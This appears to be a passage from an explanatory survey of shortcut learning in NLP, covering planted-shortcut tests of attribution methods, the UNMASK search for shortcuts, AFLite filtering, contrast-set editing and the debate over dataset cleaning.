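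5. Run the explanation method on the classifier that learned the shortcut.
6. Count how many of the top-ranked words are planted ones.

Step 4 confirms that the classifier uses the shortcut. Across three datasets and three types of shortcut, the classifiers trained on mixed data were right at least 99.7 percent of the time, while the others were right 50 percent of the time. The planted shortcuts lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by at most 0.6 points on average, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed them.

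The table shows BERT's precision, the share of top-ranked words that were planted. The ranges cover the three datasets. "Word in context" means a word determines the label only if another special word is also present, and "ordered pair" means the order of two words determines the label.

| Method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
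| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, best version | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

A gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in a word's numerical representation. The gradient's length worked best for BERT, although other researchers had dismissed it because it cannot show which label a word makes more likely. Multiplying the gradient by the representation worked poorly. The integrated gradients method averages gradients along a path from an uninformative text to the real one. LIME hides random words, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

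The ranking of attribution methods changed with the classifier. For an LSTM, gradient times input found every planted single word, while gradient length typically found only one word of each planted pair. Bastings and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that a method that works for one model or type of shortcut will work for another.

Their planted words were also unusually easy to find, since they were artificial symbols that always determined the label. Highlighting words is a poor way to show a shortcut based on grammar or on the overlap between two sentences.

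The same procedure can check whether a paraphrase test detects shortcuts. A tester can train a copy of the classifier on data with a planted shortcut, then run the full test on that copy. If the copy passes, the real classifier's passing is only weak evidence that it has no shortcut of that type.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, searches for shortcuts without requiring a person to suggest them. It has six steps:

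1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The program repairs faulty code and merges duplicates. On MultiNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to 172.
3. Statistical tests select patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part. The program keeps the ten that score highest on a mixture of strength, frequency and precision.
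4. A screening test looks at examples where the pattern is present but the correct label is not the one it usually goes with. A classifier that relies on the pattern should wrongly predict the usual label more often there than in examples without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of a sample of texts. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks that the correct label has not changed.
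6. A pattern counts as a shortcut if these edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, with a significance level of 1 percent.

The edits in step 5 are paraphrases that remove the cue, so the method could also supply them for a benchmark. One full run on MultiNLI cost less than $10 in language model fees. In a human check of 100 edits, 98 had removed the pattern correctly and 94 had preserved the label.

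On MultiNLI, removing word overlap between premise and hypothesis had the largest effects, lowering BERT's probability for entailment by 11 to 15 points. On CivilComments, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 66 points, and removing religious keywords lowered it by 43.

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to repair the classifiers. They grouped training comments by pattern and label, drew equal numbers from each group, and retrained only BERT's final layer. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of identity and label rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent, slightly above the 70.1 percent that earlier researchers had achieved with hand-labeled groups. Overall accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91.0 percent.

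A simpler search for the ten single words most associated with a label found only insults, and repairing BERT with those raised the worst-group figure to just 64.8 percent. With a different repair technique, however, the single words did better than the UNMASK patterns (69.3 against 66.0 percent), so the patterns are not always the better choice for repair.

UNMASK can find only patterns that a short line of code can express, which excludes topic and style, two of the cues most likely to survive a paraphrase. In one set of preference data, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that they cannot tell whether that set had no surface shortcuts or only ones the code could not express.

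Another limit is that an automated search that learns from a classifier's mistakes has few examples to learn from if the shortcut almost never fails in the available data. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a study of images, predicted that such a search would confirm the true shortcut on at least four of five datasets. The prediction failed under a strict matching rule, partly because the rule did not accept plurals such as "watermarks", but held under a looser rule for one of the random seeds. On one dataset, the images available to the search included almost no errors and none like those in the harder test.

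### Filtering out easy examples

Dataset builders can also try to remove shortcuts before anyone trains on the data. AFLite, an algorithm introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019), deletes examples that a simple classifier finds too easy, without needing to know which cue makes them easy. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the procedure:

1. Fine-tune a model such as RoBERTa on a small part of the data, then set that part aside. Use the model to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers.
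2. Split the remaining examples at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a simple linear classifier on the training part and let it predict the held-out labels. Repeat this with many different splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct. An example with 36 correct predictions out of 40 scores 0.9.
4. Delete a fixed number of the examples with the highest scores, as long as they are above a threshold.
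5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until too few examples pass the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

Repeating the filtering matters because deleting some examples changes which cues work in the rest. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa still scored 72.1 percent on the remaining examples, compared with 62.6 percent after the full procedure.

The table shows how the full procedure changed SNLI. Accuracy is in percent, and the random sample shows the effect of less training data.

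| | Original SNLI | Random sample of the same size | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 550,000 | 92,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa lost 30 points, and the smaller training set explains only about 4 of them. The hypothesis-only score also fell sharply, to 48.5 percent, so the filter removed many annotation artifacts, though some probably remain. People lost 10 points as well. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may delete examples that are easy for legitimate reasons, so part of RoBERTa's loss is probably unrelated to shortcuts.

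Tests with different cues provide better evidence. One such test is HANS, which targets reliance on word overlap. After training on a less strictly filtered version of SNLI with 182,000 examples, RoBERTa's accuracy on three kinds of non-entailment examples in HANS was 94, 46 and 39 percent. After training on all of SNLI, it was 88, 28 and 22 percent. Results on most of the other tests changed little.

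Filtering a test set may be unfair to the model used as the filter, because it targets that model's weaknesses. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 models as filters and found that stronger ones produced harder tests. In smaller experiments on datasets written to fool a particular model, that model lost disproportionately more accuracy than others. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect which model the test was built against.

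### Editing examples to change the label

Instead of deleting examples, dataset builders can add edited ones. Gardner and colleagues, who argue that no single word should predict the label, worked out how often the edits should change it. Let p be the share of original examples containing a word that have a certain label, and let s be the probability that an edit changes the label. If the word stays in the text and changes of label are unrelated to the original label, the share among the edited examples is

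p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s.

Suppose 90 percent of the reviews containing "awful" are negative. If no edit changes the label, 90 percent of the edited reviews are also negative. If every edit changes the label, the share falls to 10 percent, and "awful" predicts a positive label as strongly as it previously predicted a negative one. If half the edits change the label, the share is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50 percent, and the word no longer predicts the label.

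Gardner and colleagues checked this using the edits to two datasets from Gardner's earlier work on contrast sets. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the typical word had an s of 0.43, and almost none of the words in the edited questions correlated significantly with a label. In the film reviews, every edit had changed the label, and about as many words correlated significantly with a label in the edited texts as in the originals.

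They warn that the theory rests on assumptions human editors cannot fully meet. For example, an editor who always makes a review positive by adding "superb" creates a new artifact. They therefore recommend checking word-label correlations throughout editing and, where possible, using different editing methods for the training and test sets. Because paraphrases keep the label and contrast examples change it, writing equal numbers of each would bring a benchmark close to the recommended rate of label changes.

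### Whether cleaning removes too much or too little

Schwartz and Stanovsky object that cleaning can leave subtler cues in place and remove the defaults that language users need. They would rather provide richer context, such as the year in a question about who is president, and train models to abstain or ask when the context is insufficient.

As evidence that subtler cues remain after filtering, they cite how quickly models improved on three filtered benchmarks. When the benchmarks came out, the best models scored 59 percent on SWAG, 47 percent on HellaSwag and 79 percent on WinoGrande. Within a year or two, larger models reached 86, 93 and 90 percent. These gains are consistent with models using the remaining cues, but the larger models may also have been better at the tasks themselves, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

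Incomplete cleaning can still be useful. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that it removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalization, as the HANS results suggest. Losing defaults is also less serious in a test set than in training data. A model can learn from ordinary text that "awful" is usually negative, and the test can measure whether it still classifies correctly when the context reverses that.

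Benchmark builders can use AFLite to sort examples into easy and difficult groups, as Srikanth and colleagues did for ParaNLU, rather than to delete the easy ones. This keeps legitimate easy examples in the test, and a separate score for each group shows how much of a model's accuracy depends on them.
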